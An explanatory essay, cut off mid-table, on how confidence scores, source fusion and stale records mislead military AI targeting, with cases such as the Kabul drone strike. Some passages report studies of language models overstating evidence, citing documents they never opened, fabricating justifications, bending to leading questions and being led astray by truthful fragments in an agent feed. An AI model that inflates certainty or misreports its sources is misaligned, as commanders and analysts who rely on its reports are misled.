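In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the best-known military case of overconfidence, a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with slanting views of one surface-to-surface missile at a time. When the Air Force switched to a second sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent. If 90 percent was its average confidence, its ECE was at least 0.65, more than four times that of the invented detector.

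Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. He said it lacked the near-vertical views and scenes with several missiles that the second sensor supplied. The sensor, viewing angle and number of missiles all changed at once, so the test can't show which change hurt performance most. Defense One adds that such gaps are hard to fill because armed forces often have plenty of imagery of one type and very little of any other. Nobody can photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side the way carmakers can photograph pedestrians, so developers increasingly make artificial training images.

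Military Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The difference matters because the Air Force found the program's errors by checking its answers against the test's known correct ones.

The case is old and concerns one experimental program. Defense One does not give the number of images, and the two percentages don't describe the models in Maven today. But recent models still make the same kind of error when conditions change.

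### Why calibration fails in a new theatre

A change in the base rate alone can ruin calibration. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test range where half the vehicles are launchers. Among vehicles it scores at 0.87, there are 87 launchers for every 13 other vehicles, or odds of about 6.7 to 1. The detector is then used on farmland where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher. If launchers and other vehicles look just as they did on the range, the odds shrink by a factor of 99, and a score of 0.87 means a 6 percent chance of a launcher.

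Image quality also varies in practice, and poor images can make confidence scores less reliable. Lehmann and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to each of 16 existing image models and tested them on four collections of satellite and aerial images. They added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell from 84 to 34 percent. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.03 to 0.40 for models pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.04 to 0.24 for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Almost all the models became overconfident, especially those pretrained on satellite or aerial images.

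A buyer can't avoid the problem by choosing the model with the best calibration in clear weather. Lehmann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between models' calibration rankings in clear weather and under cloud, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Models' robustness rankings also differ across real changes of place, sensor and season. In the benchmark from *EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026), none of the top three models came first in more than two types of change.

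The cloud was simulated and the pictures showed types of land, not weapons, so the exact numbers won't apply to a battlefield. The error will probably be in the same direction there, because it was in the same direction under cloud, noise and blur.

The user gets no warning because checking a score requires knowing the right answer. Annotators supply that answer in a test, but in a war it may come days later, from somebody who inspects the wreckage, or never. The score also does not reliably drop, since the detector computes it from the same misleading patterns as the label. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, concluded in 2026 that neither operators nor current systems can be relied on to notice such failures consistently as they happen. Many users would not even have a calibration figure for clear weather to start from. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers on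 models for satellite and aerial imagery and found that none reported a measure of calibration.

### Recalibration and ensembles

The easiest remedy is to correct the scores afterwards. In temperature scaling, developers divide all the raw numbers by a constant T before the final formula turns them into scores. They choose the T that best fits a set of labelled images. A T above 1 lowers high scores without changing which label comes first. With two classes, a T of 3 turns 0.87 into 0.65, which happens to match the share of correct answers in the fourth row of the table.

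How well the correction works depends on the images used to fit it. Lehmann and colleagues fitted T on 400 clear images per collection. It improved the scores on other clear images, but under cloud the ECE of the satellite models went from 0.400 to 0.403. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result for detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. When the input was corrupted, recalibrated models did little better than uncalibrated ones. The paper's own method also accounts for how densely earlier data cover cases like the new one. It gave consistently better class scores, including when the researchers calibrated on street scenes from Boston and tested on scenes from Singapore. An army could instead recalibrate on labelled images from the new theatre, once it has them.

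An ensemble is a group of models whose scores the software averages. If the members disagree, the average falls, which is useful when they make different mistakes. But five detectors trained without images of irrigation trucks may all label one a launcher. In Lehmann and colleagues' tests, ensembles of five helped somewhat under moderate cloud, but large errors remained. For one model, the ensemble reduced ECE by 0.026 at the middle level of cloud and increased it by 0.027 at the heaviest. The tests were a rather weak trial of ensembles because the five members shared the same underlying image model and differed only in the final step.

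The same study tested a different final step, a Gaussian process, which computes a range of plausible answers instead of one. It roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud but tripled the ECE on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. It might therefore suit an army that expects heavy cloud better than one in a desert, where most images would be clear.

### Flagging unfamiliar images and declining to answer

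Another approach leaves the score unchanged and adds an alarm for images that differ from the training data. Almansour and Tonguz (2026) tried several such alarms in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*. They trained classifiers on one collection of aerial scenes and tested them on another with the same classes. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent.

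Alarms that judged one image at a time took less than four milliseconds but were unreliable. When set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar images, they also flagged between 83 and 88 percent of the familiar ones, so an operator would soon ignore them. Tests that compared a whole batch of images with the training data did better, and generally improved as the batch grew from 16 images to 64. A headquarters could use a batch test to learn that its detector has been working in unfamiliar conditions since fog set in, but the test is less useful to a commander who has ten minutes to decide about one truck.

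Alarms that use a model's internal calculations may draw on more information than those that use only its final score. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) tested one such alarm in 17 settings, where it matched the best existing methods without clearly beating them. For radar images, *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists reliable uncertainty estimates and the recognition of unfamiliar targets as future work.

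Even a perfect alarm for unfamiliar images would not reliably show when the model was wrong. Almansour and Tonguz's smallest model was right about 84 percent of the time on the new collection, so most unfamiliar images did not lead to mistakes. A good decoy, or a farm truck that closely resembles the launchers in the training data, may not look unfamiliar.

Abstention means that the software withholds its least certain answers and passes those images to a person. It works as long as low scores mark the likely mistakes. Lehmann and colleagues had each model withhold the 10 percent of answers with the lowest scores. As the images got worse, the gain in accuracy shrank to nothing, and abstaining made the most overconfident models less accurate. On average, about one test image in ten was strongly distorted, wrongly classified and scored above 0.9, which is too high for any sensible cut-off to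 catch. *SHRUG-FM* (2025) therefore proposes basing abstention on three signals together: whether the input is unusual, whether the model's internal representation of it is unusual, and how uncertain the final prediction is.

Abstention also requires people to handle the detections that the system leaves undecided. A rule that abstains on 10 percent of detections would send analysts 100,000 images for every million detections. A rule that responded properly to bad weather would send the most images on the days when they are hardest to read.

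### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels and comes with a mathematical guarantee. A simple version works like this:

1. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each one, compute how badly the right label fits, for example as 1 minus its score.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate ε, sort the n values from smallest to largest, and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 99 images and a miss rate of 10 percent, that is the 90th.
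4. For a new image, keep every label whose misfit is no larger than that value.

If the 90th value is 0.92, the software keeps every label with a score of at least 0.08. Had the farm truck scored 0.87 as a launcher, 0.10 as a truck and 0.03 as a tank, the commander would see "launcher or truck", which is much more useful than "launcher". The guarantee, which *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) states compactly, is that

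P(the right label is in the set) ≥ 1 − ε.

The conformal prediction guarantee holds for any detector, because a bad detector produces larger prediction sets. But it rests on exchangeability, the assumption that every order of the n old images and the new one is equally likely. War breaks this assumption because armies move, seasons change, and an enemy who learns what the detector finds will hide those things. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee also fails if the classes become more or less common, even when the images themselves look the same.

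It also holds on average across all cases, not for each class. If launchers are 1 percent of vehicles, the sets could omit the right label for every launcher and still include the right label for 99 percent of vehicles.

Coverage can fall sharply when exchangeability fails. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) set a 90 percent target for five models that predict kidney disease. Four met it on patients from the original data, but on a different group of patients, coverage ranged from 21 to 25 percent.

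Results on satellite images are better when the calibration data come from many regions. Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026), in *Multi-source conformal prediction*, used images from five parts of the world with 62 possible labels, and picked the region most similar to each new image. Coverage was 88.6 percent against a target of 90, but the median set held about seven labels. A set that large accurately reflects how much the image shows, but it would rarely be enough to base a decision on. The test images also came from the same five regions as the calibration images. *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (Yang and Jin, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee by merging the sets that each region would produce. The guarantee holds for any mix of the sampled regions, but not for a region that nobody sampled.

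If conditions can change in any way, only a weaker guarantee is possible. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes an approach that guarantees coverage on average over a long stream of cases. It adjusts after each result, so it needs to be given the right answers as it goes.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts had to settle what their own expressions of doubt meant long before detectors produced scores. In 1951 a US estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who ran the office that wrote it, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the standards for American analysis, now ties such words to numbers. The 2015 version gives this scale:

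| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

In the directive, confidence concerns the basis for a judgement, such as the quality of the sources and the analyst's grasp of the subject, while likelihood concerns the event. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Analysts must also explain where their uncertainty comes from.

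An analyst might write that the vehicle by the barn is likely a launcher, then add that confidence in this judgement is low because it rests on forty seconds of video taken from one side in low sun. Engineers call the detector's 0.87 a confidence score, but it corresponds at best to the analyst's "likely". The detector produces no equivalent of the analyst's confidence level, so a score of 0.87 looks the same in fog as in familiar terrain, though an analyst would report different levels of confidence in the two cases. The closest machine counterpart to the analyst's low confidence is an alarm for unfamiliar images.

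In 2014 David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared about 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts with what later happened. They found that the analysts were well calibrated but somewhat underconfident, whereas the image models were overconfident under cloud.

### What a coloured symbol leaves out

Once the software puts a red symbol on the map, a detection scored 0.51 can look the same as one scored 0.99. The 200 detections in the hypothetical example would become 200 symbols, 75 of them wrong. If the software showed only detections scored above 0.90, there would be 60 symbols, 12 of them wrong, but 77 correct detections would be left off the map. Whoever sets that cut-off decides which detections the commander sees, and the commander may not know what the cut-off is.

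The symbol also omits the second-best label, so nobody learns that "truck" was the alternative. It also hides how uncertainty compounds across detections. A commander who sees three launchers close together may conclude that they form a missile battery. If each detection has a 65 percent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 27 percent of the time.

Empty parts of the map are harder still to interpret, because a blank area may mean that nothing is there, that the detector missed something or that no camera covered it. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) explains that a detector gives no probability that an area is free of launchers, and tries to derive one from two detectors' ordinary scores. For areas of one size, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.99, close to the worst possible. Recalibration cut it to 0.002, but for areas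 of other sizes the error was roughly as high as before recalibration.

A display can show more than this. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes an imagined target list in which every entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. Such a list would give users much of the information that the symbol leaves out, provided that the confidence level is calibrated for the place and the weather and that users take it into account.

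### How well language models state their own confidence

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word, but users rarely see these probabilities. It can also write "I am 90 percent sure", but it generates that sentence like any other text. This stated confidence can differ from the computed probabilities, and neither is necessarily calibrated.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's hidden probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after the training that turned the model into an assistant, which means its probabilities became less reliable. At about the same time, Miao Xiong and colleagues studied the confidence that models state in their written answers and found that it was mostly between 80 and 100 percent, well above their accuracy. Those models are long out of date,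 and their successors are right far more often. There appears to be no public measurement of how well the models now in Maven state their confidence on military questions.

Agreement between repeated answers may be a better guide. In the *EarthRecord* test on changes in land, three matching answers from Claude Opus 5.5 would have been right at least 90 percent of the time. This is a worst-case estimate, which assumes that the model repeated the same wrong answer on every question it failed in all three runs. The figure could fall in a new theatre, just as a detector's calibration gets worse there.

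An assistant that receives "launcher, 0.87" from a detector may well report "high confidence that this is a launcher". An intelligence reader would take that phrase as a statement about the quality of the evidence, although it is based only on an unchecked score. CSET, the Georgetown centre, warns that language models can also fabricate justifications, so the assistant might invent a reason for its confidence.

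## Correlating sources: when reports confirm one another

Before the red symbol appeared on the map, the software had linked the farm truck to a radio intercept, a villager's report and a three-year-old database entry. Each link makes the label "launcher" look better supported. But the map doesn't show whether the reports concern the same truck or whether they could all be wrong for the same reason, and the label's actual support depends on both.

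### Association, fusion and inference

Correlating reports involves three tasks: deciding whether two reports concern the same object (association), combining them into one estimate (fusion), and working out what the overall pattern means (inference).

Association software typically compares the distance between two reported positions with their likely errors. Suppose the equipment that located the radio is typically off by 500 metres in each direction. A truck 400 metres away fits well, but so does nearly everything else within a kilometre. If there are four vehicles or buildings per square kilometre in that area, the truck is one of about a dozen candidates. Software that picks the nearest object will always find a match, even if the radio's owner isn't on the map.

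To match reports about people, the software compares names, phone numbers, addresses and known associates. Names have several spellings and phones change hands, so it can merge two people's records. In September 2010, US special forces in Afghanistan killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. The NATO-led force said the attack had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor of Takhar province. Its analysts had followed a phone and concluded that both names belonged to one man. Clark, in *The Takhar attack*, found overwhelming evidence that they were two different men. False mergers are hard to notice because the combined file, with one man's movements and the other's rank, looks more complete than either original.

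The software can also make the opposite mistake and count one object as two. If the farm truck drives behind a wood and the software fails to recognise it as the same vehicle on the other side, the map shows two launchers.

Language models can now do some of this matching. *Natural Language Input, Semantic Track Representation, and LLM Inference* (2026) describes a design for sharing information about ships in which a model judges whether two descriptions probably refer to the same individual. The system stores a source, a time and a confidence value with each observation, so a person could later check the basis for merging two descriptions.

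Fusing two positions usually means taking an average weighted toward the more precise report. If a drone locates a truck to within about 10 metres and a radar to within about 20, the drone's position gets four times the weight, and the combined error is about 9 metres. This works well if both sensors saw the same truck. If they saw two trucks 100 metres apart, the fused position lies 20 metres from one and 80 from the other. The map then shows a truck where there is none, with a smaller stated error than either sensor had.

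Inference goes beyond the position and label of each object. For example, a launcher, a radio and a depot might together suggest a missile unit preparing to fire. Older systems relied on rules that experts wrote by hand. The ship design has a language model rank possible explanations, using what it learned in training about smuggling or attack patterns. Such patterns can also fit innocent activity, since a farm has long vehicles, radios and a storage building too, so the inference could be wrong even if every association were right.

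### Two reports and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule says how far a new report should change an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the report is if the vehicle is a launcher than if it isn't. Suppose one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. The detector's report is 20 times more likely for a launcher, so the odds become 20 to 99, a probability of about 17 percent. A second report then also calls the vehicle a launcher. Taken alone, this report would also be 20 times more likely for a launcher.

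| Second report | Likelihood ratio, given the first report | Final odds | Probability of a launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the detector's | 20 | 400 to 99 | 80% |
| Partly prone to the same mistake | 2 | 40 to 99 | 29% |
| A copy of the detector's | 1 | 20 to 99 | 17% |

The 29 percent figure could apply to the villager's report, even though he has never heard of the detector. Suppose he recognises 80 percent of launchers and mistakes 4 percent of other vehicles for them, so that he is 20 times as likely to report a launcher when the vehicle is one. But the vehicles that fool the detector are mostly trucks loaded with pipes, and he mistakes 40 percent of those for launchers. Once the detector has reported a launcher, he is therefore only twice as likely to agree when the report is right as when it is wrong. Even observers who have never spoken are independent only if each is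 no more likely to be wrong when the other is.

Shared errors quickly reduce the value of extra reports. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread, and any two have a correlation of ρ, then k reports are worth k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, ten reports are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more reports can't raise that above two.

### How one observation gets counted repeatedly

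Suppose the drone unit sends its detection to brigade headquarters at 06:12. The brigade passes it to an allied force, whose system displays it as an allied track. An officer mentions it in the morning summary, and a program that reads summaries creates a new database entry. By 07:00, a commander who looks up the area finds four records of a launcher. All four come from the same detection, so the probability is still 17 percent. Treating them as independent would multiply the odds by 20 four times, giving 160,000 to 99, or a probability of over 99.9 percent.

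Engineers call this double counting, or data incest when information returns to where it started. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that even when no one has copied a whole report, data streams can be correlated because they use the same map or prior estimate, or because one already includes measurements from the other. For example, two drones that rely on the same inaccurate map will agree on a wrong position.

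People have made the same mistake without software. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American intelligence circulated about 100 reports from an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who described mobile biological weapons laboratories that did not exist. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the assessment of those laboratories had rested almost entirely on him.

Many military systems also take in public news, which contains a lot of repetition. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9 percent of 200,000 English-language articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The real share is higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the full collection and many near-copies fell outside it. The copies came mostly from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner and syndicated content.

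They also tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. They showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had nothing but the reports to go on. The figures are the percentage of false claims that each model accepted:

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
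| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

All four models are old or small by the standards of late 2026. For the two Gemini models, the rise from one report to three copies was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so copies could add little. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded well to the note, while Llama 3.2 and phi4 hardly responded to it. A warning about shared sources may therefore have no effect on a particular model, and only testing that model would show whether it works.

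### Provenance and the cost of counting each source once

The most direct remedy is to record the provenance of each piece of information, meaning where it came from. Each observation gets an identifier when a sensor or person makes it, and every later report lists the observations it draws on. Before combining reports, the software merges these lists and counts each observation once. The four records of the launcher would then count as one.

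*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* applies a similar test to web searches. The 2026 paper has an evaluator trace each source's "evidence root", the origin of its support. Two outlets that republish the same press release share a root, while two reporters who separately interview witnesses to the same event do not.

That test detects copied reports, but not observers who are prone to the same mistake. The villager's report and the drone's have different origins, but both could still be wrong about the pipes in the same way. Someone would also have to ask what else could have produced each report.

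Each transfer also has to preserve a report's provenance. An agency may remove a source's identity to protect it, and an ally then can't tell whether its own informant is the same person. If the provenance is missing, software can look for similar wording, but this fails when a language model rewrites the text. Metales and colleagues' detector found 92 percent of reprints with ordinary edits and none of the 600 versions reworded by three language models. They then compared the names in each report with those in earlier ones, expecting a rewrite to mention few new people or places. The comparison separated the artificial rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly, but it recognised only 17 percent of real articles that drew on the same source.

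Removing suspected copies still reduced the share of false claims that the language model phi4 accepted. In a test on 15,084 real articles with inserted claims, phi4 accepted between 57 and 67 percent of the false claims before the copies were removed. When it was given only one report from each detected group of copies, that fell to 9 percent for exact copies and 34 percent for rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points.

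Counting each source only once can cost much more when its reports really do add information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, measured this with an artificial yes-or-no question. Two sources each gave three reports, and each report was right 65 percent of the time. The researchers varied how strongly one source's errors were correlated and calculated the correct probability for every case. The figures below are the average squared distance from that probability, so lower is better:

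| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 |
| Use each source's earliest report | 0.045 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Use the majority of each source's reports | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0 |

An error of 0.045 means the estimates were typically off by about 21 percentage points. In this set-up, discarding good evidence was worse than counting copies three times. Taking each source's majority view avoided much of the loss and still protected against copies.

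Shao and colleagues also gave the problem to language models. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly right without special instructions. When told to use only each source's earliest report, they did so, and their answers got worse whenever the later reports added information. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three exact copies as nearly three separate reports, so the same instruction improved its answers on copies but worsened them on independent reports. However, the prompts stated exactly how dependent the reports were, which an analyst would rarely know. The results show that leading models can do the arithmetic when told the dependence, but they are little evidence of whether the models could discover it themselves.

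### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection is a method for combining estimates such as positions when nobody knows how much their errors have in common. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced it in 1997. Each estimate comes with a variance, the square of its typical error, or with a matrix of such values (a covariance, written P) if it has several dimensions. If the errors were independent, the software would add the inverses of the two covariances. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them instead:

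P⁻¹ = ω P_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P_B⁻¹, with ω between 0 and 1.

The software usually picks the ω that minimizes the resulting uncertainty. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. Ordinary fusion would give a combined variance of 0.5, which would be unjustified if one estimate were a copy of the other. Covariance intersection gives 1 for any ω.

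Covariance intersection does better when the estimates are accurate about different things. Suppose one sensor measures the truck's east–west position to within 10 metres and its north–south position to within 40, and another does the reverse. Covariance intersection gives about 14 metres in both directions, and ordinary fusion about 10. If the errors were independent, using covariance intersection has doubled the area the commander has to search without need. If they weren't, the truck might well have been outside the smaller area given by ordinary fusion.

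The same idea works for the launcher. Giving each of two reports half weight multiplies the odds by the square root of 20 twice, which is the same as multiplying them by 20 once, so the estimate stays at 17 percent. That is right if the second report copies the first, but if the reports are independent, the estimate should be 80 percent. An army that always halved the weights would miss real launchers that several sensors had independently confirmed.

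*Revisiting Split Covariance Intersection* (2025) discusses variants that give tighter results when engineers know some of the correlations. Sending all raw measurements to one station generally produces better estimates, but a network that divides the work among stations is more robust and easier to expand. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* suggests that stations exchange only what each new measurement adds to the existing estimate, because that part is closer to independent. It also recommends comparing actual errors with stated ones, since a persistent mismatch suggests an overlooked correlation.

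None of this corrects a false association. Covariance intersection also needs an accurate error estimate from each sensor, so it would not have fixed the Air Force program's overconfidence.

### How earlier output and expectations return as confirmation

A system's earlier errors can also appear to confirm its later ones. If the software mislabels a truck as a launcher on Monday and saves "launcher by the barn," a search after the same error on Tuesday will return Monday's record as a previous sighting at the same place. An analyst who then accepts Tuesday's detection may add it to the images used to retrain the detector, so that the training data includes a truck labeled as a launcher.

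In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured a version of this in two small language models. They trained the models to estimate probabilities from reports, then repeatedly fed each model's own estimate back to it as another report. The prompts made clear that these reports contained no new observations. After eight rounds, the models' odds had typically shifted by a factor of about three. A shift of that size in the wrong direction would raise a commander's estimate from 17 percent to more than 35 percent.

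Huang and colleagues then trained the models to keep their estimates steady when a report only relayed old evidence and to change them when it added something new. The drift fell by about 90 percent, and the models' response to new evidence also became more accurate. However, the prompts included the full history of every report, which military databases often lack.

An analyst's expectations can create the same kind of loop. On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone strike killed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, and nine members of his family. Analysts had followed his white Toyota Corolla for eight hours. The official investigation blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns", The Intercept (2021) reported. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who led the investigation, told reporters that what probably broke down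 was "not the intelligence, but the correlation" of it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

The individual matches were weak. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that analysts were looking for a white Corolla, although Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan. They saw Ahmadi receive a laptop bag, and the airport bomber had used one. They thought the water containers he filled were explosives. If Kabul had 200,000 cars and one in ten was a white Corolla, the description would fit 20,000 cars. A laptop bag adds very little, since office workers carry them every day. Once the analysts suspected Ahmadi's car, they linked whatever he did to the expected attack, and nobody checked how many other Corolla drivers also carried bags.

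Software doesn't necessarily correct for this, because a user can pass on an expectation in the wording of a question. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 leading language models on data with known answers. The models that were most accurate when asked neutrally were often the most likely to change their conclusions when pushed towards a particular answer. Even an excellent model may therefore answer "What is this?" more reliably than "What shows that this is a launcher?"

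### Language models that summarise and link reports

Language models are suited to summarising and linking reports because they can process many formats and languages, but their output can sound more certain than the reports it is based on.

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this "smoothing". They had seven AI systems write research reports and extracted the main conclusions. For each conclusion, one program searched the cited documents for support and another searched them for limits or contradictions. A language model then scored how far the conclusion overstated the evidence. Conclusions that scored 3 or more out of 5 were considered materially misleading.

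By this measure, GPT-5.6 Sol smoothed 25 to 27 percent of its conclusions, depending on the set of questions. Claude Opus 5.5 smoothed 45 to 54 percent, and Gemini Deep Research 85 to 93 percent. These figures may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's verdicts that a claim was misleading. The reports also covered scientific and general topics, not military intelligence. The differences between systems are still large enough to matter when an army chooses one.

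The researchers describe three common patterns, all of which could affect the farm truck:

- **Scope expansion** drops the conditions under which a finding holds. "Likely a launcher, on forty seconds of video from one side" becomes "a launcher".
- **Unsupported composition** joins separate findings into something that none of them established. The truck, radio and depot become "a missile unit operating from the depot".
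- **Premature closure** presents an open question as settled. If one source calls the truck a launcher and another a farm vehicle, the summary might simply say that analysts have identified a launcher.

Part of the cause is that the systems often cite documents they haven't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2 percent. They worked mainly from search excerpts, which often omit caveats. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of misleading conclusions fell from 29 to 12 percent for Luna and from 61 to 25 percent for Sonnet. Neither change alone reduced the share nearly as much. An intelligence assistant that is given only the title and first lines of each report will probably have the same problem, even if it is carefully instructed to include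 caveats.

A long report can also seem to contradict itself. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes a report on a hacking campaign that could be read as giving the method of attack both as a malicious link and as unknown. A model had to work out from context which was meant. According to the paper, tests on short extracts overestimate how well models perform. Newer models are much better at reading, but if a report does contradict itself, a summary still has to show the contradiction.

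Invented links between facts are harder to find than false statements, because every fact may be correct. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studied groups of AI agents that read a shared feed, and found that true fragments could lead them to a false conclusion. More than half accepted it even when the group decided by majority vote, or when another model reviewed the original material. Several agents had repeated the same unsupported connection, which then looked like agreement. The paper proposes recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent added. This record would also show what needs correcting when a premise turns out to be false, but the correction also has to reach the systems that use the conclusion. Before the Minab strike, an analyst's note never reached the target database.

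Adding agents is a poor substitute for adding evidence. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that three agents may provide much less independent information than their three messages suggest if they share a model family, document collection or earlier tool. For example, if three assistants all receive "launcher, 0.87" from the same detector, their reports rest on a single observation.

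### Searching for contrary evidence and keeping rival hypotheses

Supporters of automation can reply that software may be better than people at looking for evidence against a favoured account, because it doesn't get tired or attached to a theory and can check thousands of documents for a contradiction. Some experimental evidence supports this. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave the models the supporting and contrary evidence that their programs had collected, Luna's revised reports gained 4.4 points and Sonnet's gained 12 on a scoring guide written by experts. Revision without that evidence added about one point or less.

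The US defence research agency DARPA tried to build this approach into intelligence analysis well before the current language models. DARPA (2017) announced Active Interpretation of Disparate Alternatives (AIDA), a programme to generate several explicit interpretations of the same events. The agency was worried that analysts often study text, speech, images and video separately and settle on one interpretation, dropping alternatives that lack support even when nothing contradicts them. According to DARPA's *AIDA* programme page, combining the results late can produce a "single apparent consensus view" that doesn't reflect a true consensus.

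AIDA's software was meant to translate information from all these media into a common format, assemble it into rival hypotheses and give each one a confidence measure. Users could change the hypotheses or suggest their own. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran three rounds of evaluation, in which teams had to produce coherent interpretations of a stream of documents (NIST, *AIDA Phase 3 Evaluation Plan V1.4*). The programme is now complete. One team, led from the University of Southern California, gave the Air Force Research Laboratory software for detecting conflicting claims, according to its final report, *GAIA* (Freedman, Chang and colleagues, 2023). This shows that the work produced usable software, but not that the software helped analysts reach better conclusions.

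Two features of the design could have reintroduced the original problem. AIDA based its confidence partly on how coherent each hypothesis was, and a false hypothesis can be very coherent. DARPA also wanted the hypotheses to influence how the software analysed further images and text. This can help with a blurred picture, but if the hypothesis "missile unit" makes the detector more likely to report launchers, the next launcher it reports is weaker evidence for a missile unit. The software would have to keep a separate record of what it detected in the image before applying the hypothesis.

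Intelligence analysts have a manual technique for the same purpose, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. *Before the Action* (2026) includes this method among 12 techniques that 15 language models could use on 988 test cases.

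Applied to the farm truck, the technique would start with three explanations: a launcher, a decoy and a truck full of pipes. The long tubes on the back, the villager's report, a radio somewhere nearby and an old depot entry fit all three, so although they looked like confirmation, they do very little to show which explanation is right. A second look at 06:30 would help far more, because it would show the farmer unloading pipes.

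## Out-of-date records and the Minab school strike

The depot entry is evidence about the truck only if the army still uses the barn. The entry is three years old, and the map doesn't show whether anyone has checked the barn since.

### When someone looked, and when the screen lit up

Suppose a satellite photographed army vehicles at the barn in March three years ago, and an analyst with a backlog created the entry that September. This morning, the software drew the depot on the commander's map within a second of the request. The March date shows how long the army has had to move out. The September date shows when the analyst created the entry, and this morning's time shows only that the network is working. People usually call such a display "real-time" because it refreshes quickly, but the information on it can still be years old.

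The entry date can mislead more than the display time, because it looks like the date someone last checked the site. If a programmer copies the entry into a new database, or a clerk corrects the spelling of the village, the software may stamp the entry with today's date. A commander who reads "updated today" will assume that somebody looked at the barn today.

Fresh imagery can add to the confusion. The map may lay a three-year-old label over last week's satellite photograph without anyone having compared the two. The commander needs to know when somebody last checked how people use the building, which can be years before the newest photograph of its roof.

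Old records of trucks and buildings also fail in different ways. A truck's position is useful only for minutes, so a missile fired at an old position will probably hit an empty field. A barn doesn't move, so a missile fired using an old record will hit the barn and whoever uses it now.

### How many records go wrong in seven years

A simple calculation shows how quickly a target list decays. If 2 percent of sites change use each year, the share of records still correct after t years is 0.98 multiplied by itself t times:

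| Years since the last check | Records still correct | Wrong records in a list of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
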